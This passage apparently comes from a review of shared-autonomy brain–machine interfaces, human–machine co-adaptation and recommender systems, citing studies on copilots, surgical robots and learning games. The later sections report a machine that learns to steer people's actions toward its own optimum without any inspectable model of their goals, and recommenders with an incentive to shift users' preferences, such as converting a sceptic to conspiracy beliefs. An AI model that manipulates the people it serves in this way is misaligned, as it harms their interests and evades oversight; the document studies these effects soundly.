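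Twelve people used the system to land a craft in a video game, and four used it to fly a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone. The system raised their success rate and reduced crashes. But learning takes many attempts, so the researchers first trained it in simulation before people used it. It is also harder to get a report of success from someone who can't press a button, for the same reason that a decoded backspace is poor evidence in a typing interface. The system computes no probability for any goal, so nobody can check whether its confidence about what the user wants is 60% or 95%.

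| Design | What the designer must supply | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then act | A list of goals and a way to infer them from the user's actions | Once one goal passes a threshold |
| Hindsight optimisation | The same, plus the cost of reaching each goal from any position | From the start, if some action suits several goals |
| Learning from task reward | Many attempts and a signal of success | Whenever the user's own action has a low expected value |

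### What the UCLA copilot knew about its targets

Lee, Kao and colleagues (2025) built the AI copilot mentioned earlier, which adds shared autonomy to a BMI with scalp electrodes (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*). According to UCLA Samueli Newsroom, three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to move the cursor to a target that lit up at one of eight positions around a circle and hold it there for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot multiplied the paralysed participant's rate of hitting targets by 3.9 and the other participants' rate by 2.1.

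In another task, participants used a robotic arm to pick up one block and put it on a particular cross:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

With the copilot, S2 also moved four blocks to four crosses in about six and a half minutes. The review gives his success rate with the copilot on this task as 93%, compared with 10 successes in 32 one-block trials. The rules probably explain much of the gap. A one-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement, but in the four-block task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

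The arm's copilot had a short list of goals. Its vision software searched the camera image for two descriptions, "small cube" and "cross". Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of an available block or cross, the copilot automatically picked up or put down a block. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, so the arm could hardly be that close to two at once. The participant selected a goal by steering near it, and the copilot supplied the precision that scalp recordings lack.

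In four of S2's seven four-block trials, the researchers used an earlier rule that also depended on where the arm was heading. Under this rule, the system twice failed to put a block on a cross that the arm had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. The researchers report time differences of 18.4, 10.7 and 5.3 seconds, so the 8 seconds in the cursor example is a realistic estimate of the time lost to a mistake.

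Someone who wanted to put a block on an empty part of the table would have had a goal that wasn't on the list. At best, the copilot would not help. At worst, the arm would pass within 2.54 cm of a cross on the way and put the block down there. Lee and colleagues note that the vision software can look for arbitrary objects, but somebody still has to specify which ones, and an empty part of the table isn't an object that it could look for.

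The cursor copilot depended on regularities too. In *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025), Sangjoon Lee, one of the researchers, says the copilot uses context such as video of the arm, the dynamics of the task, the history of control and the decoder's current output. With eight targets in fixed places, the task provides a strong prior. The prior is weaker on a web page, which may have a hundred links, none of which the user may want. The review lists unknown targets as a problem for future research.

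The improvement for S2 is still large, and a paralysed person may gladly accept a device that can only move cubes to crosses if the alternative is no device. But S2 is only one person, and Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), said that the tasks did not simulate activities of daily life, where there would be many more goals.

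### Reading the goal once

A BMI user who steers an arm can correct it at every moment, but has to keep producing neural signals. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead reads a brief stretch of neural activity once, turns it into a goal, and leaves a robot to pursue that goal using its cameras. The neural signals came from recordings of monkeys reaching towards targets, and the robot was a simulated arm facing three coloured cubes.

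The same arrangement of cubes appeared with each cube as the goal, so the robot could not work out the goal from the scene. It approached the intended cube in all 30 test scenes and lifted it in 27. The researchers then swapped in neural activity from a reach in a different direction and changed nothing else. In 16 of the scenes, the new direction pointed at another cube. The robot lifted that cube in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three, so the neural signal controlled the choice.

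The form of the signal also affected how often the robot succeeded. Over 132 scenes, it lifted the intended cube 81% of the time when it received a list of 128 numbers summarising the neural activity, and 69% when it received only the decoded direction as a label. The robot did about as well when the researchers replaced each list with the average for its direction, so the advantage did not come from finer detail about intention in each attempt.

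Movement is not always good evidence of a goal. In recordings from a maze, barriers or distractors often kept the monkey's hand from setting off straight toward the target. Signals from the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, led to successful grasps in 77% of scenes, compared with 53% for signals from the primary motor cortex, which follows the movement more closely. On straight reaches, the two areas revealed the goal about equally well. In the cursor example, a person who moves right to get around an obstacle may still want the left-hand target, but a decoder that reads only the movement will treat it as evidence for the wrong target.

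Li and colleagues point out a drawback of reading the goal only once: a wrong goal lasts for the whole grasp, whereas a wrong velocity affects only a moment of movement, which the user can correct. Their main decoder identified the direction correctly in 90.6% of test reaches, which came from the same recording as its training data. With the time savings and losses from the cursor example, acting on a decoder that accurate would save about a second on average, while acting at 70% accuracy would lose a second. But the consequences of an error might be quite different for a person who had to watch the arm grasp the wrong cup. The experiment cannot measure this, since no animal or person was controlling the arm and nobody could change their mind partway.

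### When the goal is certain and the help is poor

An assistant can know exactly what someone wants and still do it badly. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues studied this in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), using a 3D-printed model of a patient's blood vessels. Ten specialists in treating the brain's blood vessels, one trainee radiologist and two medical students had four minutes to guide a wire from the arch of the aorta into one of two arteries in the neck, as a doctor might when removing a clot after a stroke. They watched the wire on X-ray images. The researchers gave the AI system the target, so it did not have to infer the goal.

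| Who controlled the wire | Reached the target |
|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 100% |
| Person, through a robot | 95% |
| Person, through a robot, with AI advice on a screen | 92–97% |
| AI rotated the wire, person pushed it forward | 92–97% |
| AI took over on a preset stretch | 92% |
| AI took over while the person held down a button | 97% |
| AI pushed the wire forward, person rotated it | 38% |
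| AI alone | 23% |

The AI system had learned entirely in simulation, where it succeeded 81% of the time. In the physical model, small errors probably accumulated until the wire entered the wrong vessel. The people working with it corrected most of these errors, but none of the shared modes was significantly faster than steering the robot without AI or led to significantly fewer wrong turns. Working by hand was fastest, with a median of 29 seconds, compared with 64 seconds through the robot.

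Whether splitting the work helped depended on which part the person kept. When the AI system rotated the wire, the person could stop before a fork and wait until the wire pointed the right way. When the AI system did the pushing instead, it could drive the wire into a branch before the person had finished turning it. A BMI might divide the work similarly, leaving the user in charge of any step that is hard to reverse.

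With the button, people tended to hand over control at the start, and again near a difficult fork after failing to pass it themselves. They often let go when the wire entered the wrong branch. In terms of the cursor example, p has to be the probability that the help works. This is at most the probability that the system has the correct goal multiplied by the probability that it reaches that goal. A system that is 95% sure of the goal and reaches it 80% of the time has p = 76%, which is below the threshold. A system that reaches the goal only 23% of the time should not act unsupervised even if it is certain of the goal.

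These results do not contradict the UCLA study. The specialists could already do the task, so correct help saved them little, whereas S2 could not move the blocks at all. If correct help saves 12 seconds instead of 2 and wrong help still wastes 8, the threshold falls from 80% to 40%. People with less control of their own therefore have reason to accept less reliable help, even though the machine will more often do something they didn't intend.

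### Control, blame and consent

People may not want all the help a machine can give, even when that help works. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* discusses systems in which a single mental command starts a fully automatic movement. Highly automatic systems can outperform direct control, yet users preferred more control. In the surgical study, eight of the eleven radiologists ranked working by hand first, and two chose the button that let them hand over and take back control. By contrast, the editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* reports that the kitchen-robot system of Douglas and colleagues reduces users' workload as autonomy increases, without loss of accuracy. Preferences probably depend on how tiring the manual alternative is and how often the machine makes mistakes.

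The question of control is most pressing for speech BMIs because their output is presented as the user's own words. A decoder such as T15's combines neural evidence with a language model, which acts as a prior over sentences. Suppose a person tries to say "turn the light off", but the language model gives "on" nine times the probability of "off", while the neural evidence favours "off" by 7 to 3. The probability of "off" is then 20.6%, as in the second row of the table of readings, and the system prints "on". T15's neural signals are usually much clearer than this, and he can correct what he sees. But the prior does most harm to jokes, unusual names and uncharacteristic opinions, and its mistakes are fluent. UC Davis Health (2026) describes his system as a way to communicate and work, so some of its sentences go to people who cannot tell which words came from the language model.

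Completing a sentence goes further than correcting it. A system that recovers "off" from a noisy attempt to say "off" keeps the user's own word, while one that turns "light" into "Could you please turn the light off before you leave?" adds a request and a tone. The user may approve of both, but approving a sentence takes less thought than composing one, and a tired person may accept whatever is close enough. Showing the short version beside the long one would at least let the user see what the system added.

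Shared control also hides the source of a mistake. When the cursor goes right after someone tries to move it left, they may have produced a weak signal, the decoder may have misread a good one, or the copilot may have followed its prior. All three look the same on the screen, and a user who has been told to concentrate can easily blame themselves. Researchers can add to this self-blame by describing people as unable to use a BMI. Lee and colleagues excluded two people with spinal cord injuries because attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough scalp signals, but noted that other mental actions might have worked for them. An interface could show the decoded command and the copilot's adjustment separately, so that users would know which errors they could do something about and how much of a success was their own.

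Consent is difficult for a related reason. A person can agree before a session to let a copilot pick up any block the arm approaches, but that doesn't show whether they want this block now. The surgical button solves this problem because the AI system acts only while the person holds the button down, and letting go withdraws consent. Many BMI users would have to give the same permission through the decoder. If the software in the cursor example is 84.5% sure of left and asks for confirmation, a decoded "yes" raises this to 92.7%, the same as another "left" reading would. The decoder also misses 30% of the times when the person means yes. The confirmation is not an independent check because it relies on the same decoder, as does the imagined keyword for inner speech. A muscle the person can still move, or a glance at an on-screen button, would be better even if it were slow.

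Users seem to lose little when they trade authorship of precise finger positions for speed, since people with working hands seldom think about them either. They lose more if the system chooses the wrong cup or says "on" when they meant "off". Li and colleagues' substitution experiment suggests that researchers can measure this difference by changing the user's signal, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes. NI-ACT passes this test for the choice of object, but it would fail a version in which the user changed their mind halfway. A copilot with a strong prior could score well on speed and accuracy over many ordinary attempts and still fail whenever the person wanted something unexpected, so researchers should test attempts at unexpected goals separately.

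### Offering a choice instead

A recommender rarely has to rely on a single guess, because it can show several items and let the user choose. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the woodworker wants joinery tonight and a 40% chance that they want comedy. If it ranks each video separately, it will fill a slate of two with joinery, leaving a 40% chance that neither video is what they want. Showing one video of each kind covers both cases. This mixed slate is like the cursor's move to the midpoint, except that the user makes the final choice and a wrong item takes only a glance to dismiss.

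*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses when such a slate helps someone who also makes mistakes. In its model, an algorithm picks a few items from a longer list and the person picks one of those. In one example, Alice has three routes, and only the best has any value to her. On her own, she chooses it 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best for the best. She still succeeds 90% of the time if the algorithm shows her the best and second-best routes, but she always succeeds if it shows her the best and the worst, because she never confuses those two.

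The second slate comes from an algorithm that disagrees with Alice about the order of the routes. Song and colleagues call this misalignment and prove that it can help. Swapping two items that are worthless to the person improves the slate for them, because it removes an option they might be tempted to pick by mistake, while moving their favourite down the algorithm's ranking always makes the slate worse. This is only a limited argument against personalisation, because the algorithm still has to know Alice's favourite, and she cannot choose it if the algorithm leaves it out. For items of intermediate value, disagreement tends to hurt people whose choices are very unreliable.

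One slate often has to serve many people. If 99% of users have one set of tastes and 1% have the opposite, the slate with the highest total benefit can leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. This is the same problem as the 90% prior, but across a population. Song and colleagues use "uplift" to mean that every type of user does better with the algorithm than without it. Some randomness can help, because if the algorithm occasionally includes an item that only the minority likes, they will probably pick it and most others will ignore it.

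The researchers also simulated menus of three kinds of sushi, using rankings from about 5,000 people. As the simulated diners became better at recognising what they liked, a fixed menu eventually benefited fewer of them, because it left out dishes they would have chosen correctly. A slate is therefore most useful to people who are unsure, and can restrict those who know what they want.

The model assumes that the algorithm has accurate information about how tastes vary across the population and that people ignore the order of the items. Real users favour the top of the page, so the system makes more of the decision than a list of options suggests. Slates are also harder to use with a BMI. If the system shows "on" and "off" side by side, the person still has to select one, and a decoder with 70% accuracy gets that selection wrong 30% of the time. A slate lets someone resolve the system's uncertainty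 only if they can choose reliably, and it needs a "none of these" option for goals the designer did not foresee.

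## What happens when the user and the system learn at the same time

People who use an adaptive system learn how it behaves while it learns how they behave, which is called co-adaptation. This probably happened in the typing experiments, where people seem to have changed how they looked at the buttons to suit X2T. A decoder trained on old recordings learns from a fixed set of examples. During live use, each new version of the decoder changes what the user sees, so the user responds with different neural signals, which become the next training examples.

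Learning on both sides can make control worse. Suppose a cursor always goes 20° to the right of where the user wants. The user could fix this by aiming 20° to the left, and the decoder could fix it by turning its output 20° to the left. If both do so at once, the cursor goes 20° too far left. Both then correct the other way, and the cursor is 20° too far right again. If the user removes a fraction a of the error in each round and the decoder removes a fraction b, then

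next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

If the user and the decoder each correct the whole error at the same time (a = b = 1), together they overshoot, and the error never shrinks. If a + b is more than 2, the error grows. But if the user corrects the whole error and the decoder only a tenth of it (a = 1, b = 0.1), the error falls from 20° to 2° after one round and to 0.2° after two.

The example also has many solutions. The cursor goes equally straight whether the user corrects 5° and the decoder 15°, or the user corrects 15° and the decoder 5°. Measuring the cursor's accuracy can't distinguish these outcomes, although the user has to correct more in the second.

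Experiments support the worry that a decoder can adapt too quickly for its user. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, a 2023 review by Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, describes people who struggled to steer with body movements when the decoder adapted rapidly. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) notes that some stability in the decoder tends to help people who control a device by imagining movements. For speech BMIs, *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends cautious updates that take the decoder's uncertainty into account, because rapid updates could undo what the user has learned.

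Problems also arise when only the user or only the system learns. A new user may need hours or days of practice with a fixed decoder. In an EEG study that Madduri and colleagues cite, 22% of 168 beginners could not achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder, possibly because they could not produce the signals it needed.

### Can co-adaptation beat a fixed decoder?

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that a user and a decoder learning together cannot reach a better result than a user could reach with a well-chosen decoder that never changes. They call the user's way of turning intentions into neural activity the encoder. Every pairing of an encoder with a decoder has an average error, and co-adaptation is one way to search for the pairing with the lowest error. The user improves the encoder for the current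 decoder, the software improves the decoder for the new encoder, and so on.

An engineer with a good enough model can search for the best encoder-decoder pair on a computer before the user starts. The user then receives the decoder from that pair and only has to learn the matching encoder. Co-adaptation cannot find a better pair, because it can only reach pairs that the search has already considered.

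The argument assumes that neural activity depends linearly on the intended cursor position, that the decoder is a Kalman filter whose gain has settled to a constant, and that the noise has known statistics that do not change. It also assumes that the user wants to minimise the mean squared error and succeeds in learning the best encoder for doing so. A penalty rules out encoders that would need impossibly high firing rates, or patterns of joint activity far from the neurons' usual ones, which earlier studies suggest users can't learn.

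Merel and colleagues tested the approach on people whose movements drove simulated neurons. The natural way to steer the cursor sideways was to move both hands left or right together, but the researchers made the signal from this movement noisy. Other movements gave a clearer signal, such as changing the distance between the hands in one version of the experiment. The decoder the researchers had computed in advance relied on the clearer signal. People learned to use it, and in nearly every comparison they hit targets faster with it than with a decoder fitted to their natural movements. The main exceptions were two people who happened to steer with one hand in the hand-distance version. This changed the distance between their hands, so the fitted decoder got a clear signal too.

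The test showed that people can learn an unfamiliar decoder when doing so gives them better control. But both decoders stayed fixed, so the test did not compare the unfamiliar decoder with an adaptive one.

Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that co-adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. Here the decoder knows neither the intended output nor what the user is trying to minimise. The proof assumes that the possible outputs can be listed, as words can, and that one wrong output adds only a limited amount to the user's total loss. Over T outputs, co-adaptation wins with probability at least 1 − δ if

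loss with co-adaptation + ℓM√(2T ln(2/δ)) < lowest expected loss with the fixed decoder

The number ℓ is the most that one output can add to the loss. M measures how strongly outputs depend on earlier ones, and equals 1 if they don't. For example, if there are 1,000 independent words, each wrong word adds 1 to the loss, and δ is 5%, the second term is about 86. If even the best user would average 200 wrong words with the fixed decoder, co-adaptation has to produce fewer than 114 to satisfy the condition.

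The theorem does not show that any particular adaptive decoder will achieve this. Rabadi also acknowledges that the right-hand side is usually unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to find out how well the same person could have learned with a different decoder.

The two results are compatible because Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder, whereas Rabadi's comparison can use any fixed decoder, including a poor one. If all of Merel and colleagues' assumptions hold and the fixed decoder is the best one, Rabadi's condition should fail.

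For implants, the evidence most clearly conflicts with the assumption that the signal's statistics stay the same. The recordings from T5 showed that a good decoder can become almost useless within two weeks, so no fixed decoder stays the best for long. Merel and colleagues name three other possible failures: the search may be too hard to compute, the user may care about something other than squared error, and engineers may not know what the user is able to learn. They note that the last two would also make an adaptive decoder hard to tune. An adaptive decoder that updates quickly follows random fluctuations, but if it updates slowly, it may still be responding to a strategy the user has abandoned.

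An adaptive decoder usually needs to know what movement the user intended, but it can also adapt to how the user moves without estimating where they want to go. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020), in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, studied 20 healthy people who steered a cursor with sensors on their arms. For ten of them, the software kept recalculating the main directions in which the person tended to move, and used those directions to control the cursor. These ten wasted less movement than the people with a fixed decoder.

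### Leaders, followers and equilibria

Merel and colleagues assume that the user and the decoder pursue the same objective. Game theory can also describe learners whose aims differ. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own action. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, knows how the other will respond to each possible action and picks the action that works out best for itself given that response. For example, a driver acts as a leader by edging into a queue of traffic because the next car will brake.

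In the bar-shortening game of Chasnov and colleagues, the person's action h and the machine's hidden action m determined two costs:

- Human's cost: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- Machine's cost: ½m² + h² − hm

The bar's height was the square root of the human's cost. The researchers chose the formulas so that the possible outcomes would be far enough apart to tell which one people reached:

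| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the human | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Predicted end of the second experiment | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Best for the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. In the first, the machine repeatedly moved m a fraction α of the way towards h, because its cost function is lowest when m equals h. Each person played at seven values of α. With α = 0, the machine kept m at −0.2, and the person's best reply was h = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. With α = 1, m copied h immediately, so the person was in effect choosing both numbers, and the best choice was 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium.

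People's actions matched these predictions. At the slowest setting they were statistically distinguishable from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest setting the reverse was true. Faster adaptation therefore favoured the human, because it made the machine the follower. Chasnov and colleagues note that this would not have happened if people had also been adjusting their actions by gradient descent. People seem instead to have found the best response to the machine's whole rule.

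In the second experiment, the machine modelled how people responded. It followed a rule of the form m = L × h + a constant, and played two trials that differed only in the constant. It then divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own. If m rose by 0.1 and h fell by 0.02, for example, the slope of the person's response was −0.2. The machine next chose the L that would be best for itself if that slope, s, stayed the same:

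L = (1 − 2s) / (1 − s)

A slope of −0.2 gives an L of about 1.17. But a new L changes the person's best response and hence the slope, so the machine has to estimate the slope again. In theory, the process settles at a slope of about −0.54 and an L of about 1.35. The person's cost is then lower than at the start, but the machine's has more than doubled, even though each update was its best response to the person's latest behaviour.

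After ten rounds, the machine's rule had shifted significantly in the predicted direction, to the human's benefit. The shift in the actions was not statistically significant, so the evidence from this experiment is weaker.

In the third experiment, the machine steered people towards its own optimum by adjusting L in the rule m = L × h. According to the formulas, the person does best at h = 0.2 when L is 1, and the best h moves towards zero as L falls. When L reaches 5/11, the terms that made it worthwhile to move away from zero cancel, so the person does best by leaving h at 0. The rule then sets m to 0 too, which is the machine's optimum.

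By the last round, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, although L had not quite reached 5/11. At the predicted end point, the bar is about 10% taller than at the start, a small loss that still leaves the person better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

The machine did not estimate the human's cost function in any of the three experiments, so a safeguard that searched the machine for a model of the user's goals would find nothing. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person who understood how the machine was learning might reduce its advantage, but that the machine could then reason one level higher, and the two could continue this way indefinitely. They did not see this escalation in practice.

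Participants wanted a short bar throughout the experiment. The machine changed which action best served that goal, but not the goal itself. The experiment therefore demonstrates control over actions, not over preferences, which recommenders may also change.

### The same technique in the human's favour

The machine can also use people's responses to help them. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) set up a game in which the human and the machine shared one cost, ½h² + ½m², but only the human could see it, as the size of a circle. As in an assistance game, the machine had to help with a goal that only the human knew. It used pairs of trials to find the best values of h and m.

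Suppose the machine's current estimate is that m should be 0.6 and h should be 0. In the first trial, it holds m at 0.6. The person's best response is h = 0, which confirms the estimate of h. In the second trial, the machine sets m = h + 0.6, so the person can lower m by lowering h. They do best at h = −0.3, which makes m equal to 0.3. The person moved away from the best value of h to lower m, which shows that m was too high. The machine uses 0.3 as its next estimate of m, and in theory the remaining error halves with each round.

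Isa and colleagues tested this on 140 people recruited online, in versions where each side controlled one or two numbers. The machine's guesses started well away from the best point and consistently approached it over ten rounds. But the method assumes that people respond optimally to whatever rule the machine is using, and the researchers had told participants what to minimise. In everyday use, there would be no known best point to check the result against.

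Other designs explicitly estimate what the person is trying to minimize. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people tracked a target with a machine's help, switching between active and passive phases when instructed. The machine's estimate of how much they cared about position error levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped rapidly when they went passive. Researchers can inspect such an estimate, which the machine in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment did not have.

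The third experiment and the work by Isa and colleagues suggest that a machine's ability to learn from people's responses can serve either the machine or the user. The two machines used similar rules and similar pairs of trials, but one adjusted its rule to lower its own cost, while the other used people's responses to find the lowest point of a shared cost.

### Decoder settings that change how hard people work

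Most designers of assistive devices are trying to help, but they cannot copy the user's cost exactly, since people differ in how they weigh accuracy against effort. Madduri built a model in which the user and the decoder share an interest in accuracy but each have a penalty for their own effort. Her group published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The costs are:

- User's cost: tracking error + λ_E × E²
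- Decoder's cost: tracking error + λ_D × D²

In the simplest version, E is the strength of the user's muscle signal for a target one unit away, and D is how far the cursor moves for each unit of signal. The cursor then travels DE units, and the tracking error is (1 − DE)². The designer can set λ_D but not λ_E, which describes the user.

If both penalties are 0.01, E and D are both about 0.995 at the positive equilibrium, and the cursor covers 99% of the distance. If the designer raises λ_D to 0.04, D falls to 0.7 and E rises to 1.4. The cursor still covers 98% of the distance, but the user's signal has to be about 40% stronger. The model therefore predicts that raising λ_D can shift effort from the decoder to the user with little effect on accuracy. It also predicts that the user and decoder may fail to settle if one learns too fast for the other.

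Madduri tested these predictions in the forearm-muscle experiment, in which 14 people tracked a moving target in trials of five minutes each. The decoder's settings varied between trials:

| Change to the decoder | Tracking | User's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learning instead of slow | Worse, and improved less during the trial | Muscle response to the target and cursor changed less |
| Higher effort penalty | No significant difference | More effort and a slower cursor |
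| Different starting settings | No significant difference | Possibly slightly different muscle responses |

Fast adaptation made matters worse here, but it helped people in Chasnov and colleagues' first experiment. The difference is probably that their fast machine always copied h, a fixed rule that people could learn and exploit, while a fast decoder keeps changing the rule that turns muscle signals into movement.

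People also responded differently to the same setting. When a lower penalty made the decoder more sensitive, some made the same effort and got a faster cursor, others kept the same speed with less effort, and some did a bit of both. This choice between speed and ease resembles T15's choice to speak silently.

Madduri estimated "effort" in these results by fitting a straight-line relation between what people saw on the screen and their muscle signals, then measuring the size of its coefficients. Waggoner objects that these coefficients can change even if the user does not. For example, a person's muscle signal might grow with the distance to the target up to 5 cm and then stay level. With a poor decoder, the cursor is often 10 cm away, so a line fitted to the data is shallow, while with a good decoder the cursor stays within 5 cm and the line is steep. The person would appear to have adapted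 despite following the same rule with both decoders.

Waggoner also proves the converse, that a user who changes can produce the same estimates as one who does not. The proposed remedy is to make small random changes to the decoder, independent of what the user does. The response to those changes would help separate the user's learning from the effects of the decoder's learning. Longer experiments that restart the decoder less often would also help.

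Two other results make it likely that participants learned. The directions in which their muscle signals were strongest shifted during trials for all 14 people, and they tracked better in the second block of trials than in the first, with matching decoder settings. These results do not establish that the effort penalty changed people's behaviour in the way the model describes. A designer would need evidence of that to claim that a setting makes people work harder, but may not need it if they care only about how well the user and decoder work together.

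Such a setting could be useful in rehabilitation. Gillam reports that Sam Burden, one of the project's leaders, suggests an interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction. A patient might welcome the extra work, but someone using a muscle-controlled wristband all day might get tired without the manufacturer seeing any change in the performance figures. Meta Reality Labs Research, whose parent company makes such a wristband, helped fund the study.

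### Neural activity under an adaptive decoder

People already have voluntary control of their hands and forearm muscles, so these experiments can't show how the brain responds to a decoder. Studies of implants provide some of that evidence. With long practice on a fixed decoder, neural activity reorganises to suit it and settles into a stable pattern, which Madduri and colleagues compare to remembering how to ride a bike. Merel and colleagues cite studies in which neurons that the decoder did not use became less responsive. This learning has limits because users cannot freely produce every combination of neural activity.

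A decoder that keeps changing might prevent a stable pattern of neural activity from forming. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues tested this in 2014 in two monkeys with 128-channel implants in the motor cortex. The software updated the decoder only occasionally, to improve early performance and deal with changes in the signal. According to a summary by Madduri and colleagues, stable patterns still formed, and the animals retained their skill from day to day, even when the context of the task changed. The neurons' responses depended partly on the decoder, and the amount of decoder adaptation affected how much the neural activity changed.

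The decoder therefore shaped the brain activity it was decoding. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the user and how much from the decoder. Merel and colleagues point out that when both adapt and performance rises, the result may be no better than if only one had learned.

Silversmith and colleagues (2020) found similar benefits in one person paralysed in all four limbs, who had 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Over more than six months, they compared restarting the decoder each day with carrying its settings over and continuing to adapt them. When they carried the settings over, a stable neural pattern formed, and the participant could eventually use the device without recalibrating it. The participant then learned to add a mouse click without losing control of the cursor.

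Retraining a decoder from scratch every morning may thus discard some of what the user has learned, even if each new version fits that day's signals well. The same could happen when a manufacturer replaces a decoder with one that scores better on recordings. Madduri and colleagues report that gradual changes have helped users learn BMIs that were difficult at first, so a manufacturer could try switching users to a new decoder in small steps.

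## How a recommender can change preferences, and how that might be limited

A recommender may change what people want as well as what they do, unlike the machine in the bar-shortening game. This can happen in two ways, even if the designer doesn't intend it. The first is a feedback loop, in which a system that considers only the next click narrows what a person sees, and the person comes to like what they see. The second arises when a system counts later rewards, which gives it an incentive to change preferences because it can get more reward from users who are easier to satisfy.

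### Feedback loops in myopic systems

A feedback loop arises if a recommender adapts to people's tastes and those tastes shift toward what it shows them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. The effect was most common when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

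Suppose the woodworker values joinery videos at 1.1 and comedy at 1.0. Watching a video raises the value of its own kind by 0.1 and lowers the value of the other kind by 0.05. A myopic recommender shows whichever kind has the higher value, so it starts with joinery. After ten videos, joinery is worth 2.1 and comedy 0.5. If the system mistakenly shows comedy first, comedy rises to 1.1 and joinery falls to 1.05. The system then continues with comedy even if it makes no further mistakes, and after ten videos comedy is worth 2.0 and joinery 0.6.

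One early error by the recommender has reversed the woodworker's tastes. The records now correctly show a preference for comedy, but they don't show that an error caused it. After that error, the recommender picked the best available video each time, without considering how it would affect the next choice.

### The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

Carroll and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons why some preferences lead to more engagement with a recommender than others. The catalogue may contain more items that suit them, and users may engage more when their preferences are strong than when they are mild. If moving a user towards such preferences loses less engagement than it later gains, a system that maximises long-term engagement does better by moving them. Nobody has to program this, because the system can learn how users' tastes change while it learns which actions lead to reward.

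To analyse this incentive, Carroll and colleagues defined the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) in 2024. An ordinary MDP has one reward function, while a DR-MDP has one for each state the person might be in. It consists of ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, and T is the transition rule under which an action can change the person as well as the world. The other two parts are new:

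- Θ is the set of possible states of the person. Each state θ covers anything that affects how they would judge an action, including their beliefs and mood as well as their preferences.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state θ would assign to the event in which action a leads from s to s′.

The same event can therefore have several scores, one for each θ. The model does not determine which score to use, so whoever builds the system has to choose.

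The paper's main example concerns Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him a sceptic or turns him back into one. By a sceptic's values, showing the content scores −100. By a believer's values, it scores +100. A recommender trained on engagement scores each step by Bob's values at that step, so it receives −100 for the first video and +100 for each one after that. Over H steps, its total is

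−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob and leaving him alone score the same over two steps, and converting him scores higher over three or more. Converting him also scores higher from three steps onwards if doing nothing scores 10 a step, because after three steps converting him has scored 100 and leaving him alone has scored 30. A system that looks ten steps ahead scores 800 for converting him.

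The sceptical Bob would want the system never to show him such content, even if he became a believer, while the believing Bob would want the system always to show it. No policy is best by both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call a normatively ambiguous situation.

If the sceptical Bob objected more strongly and scored the first video at −1,000, converting him would raise the total score only from the twelfth step. But the believing Bob could then raise his own score, and the sceptic would have to lower his again. Adding the scores also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

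Another example in the paper shows what can go wrong with that assumption. In one state, a person rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Influence moves them to a second state, where they rate the same options 25 and 20. Always leaving them alone earns 5 a step, while constant influence soon earns 20 a step, so a system that maximises the total influences them at every step except the last. This makes the person easier to satisfy, even though they prefer to be left alone in both states.

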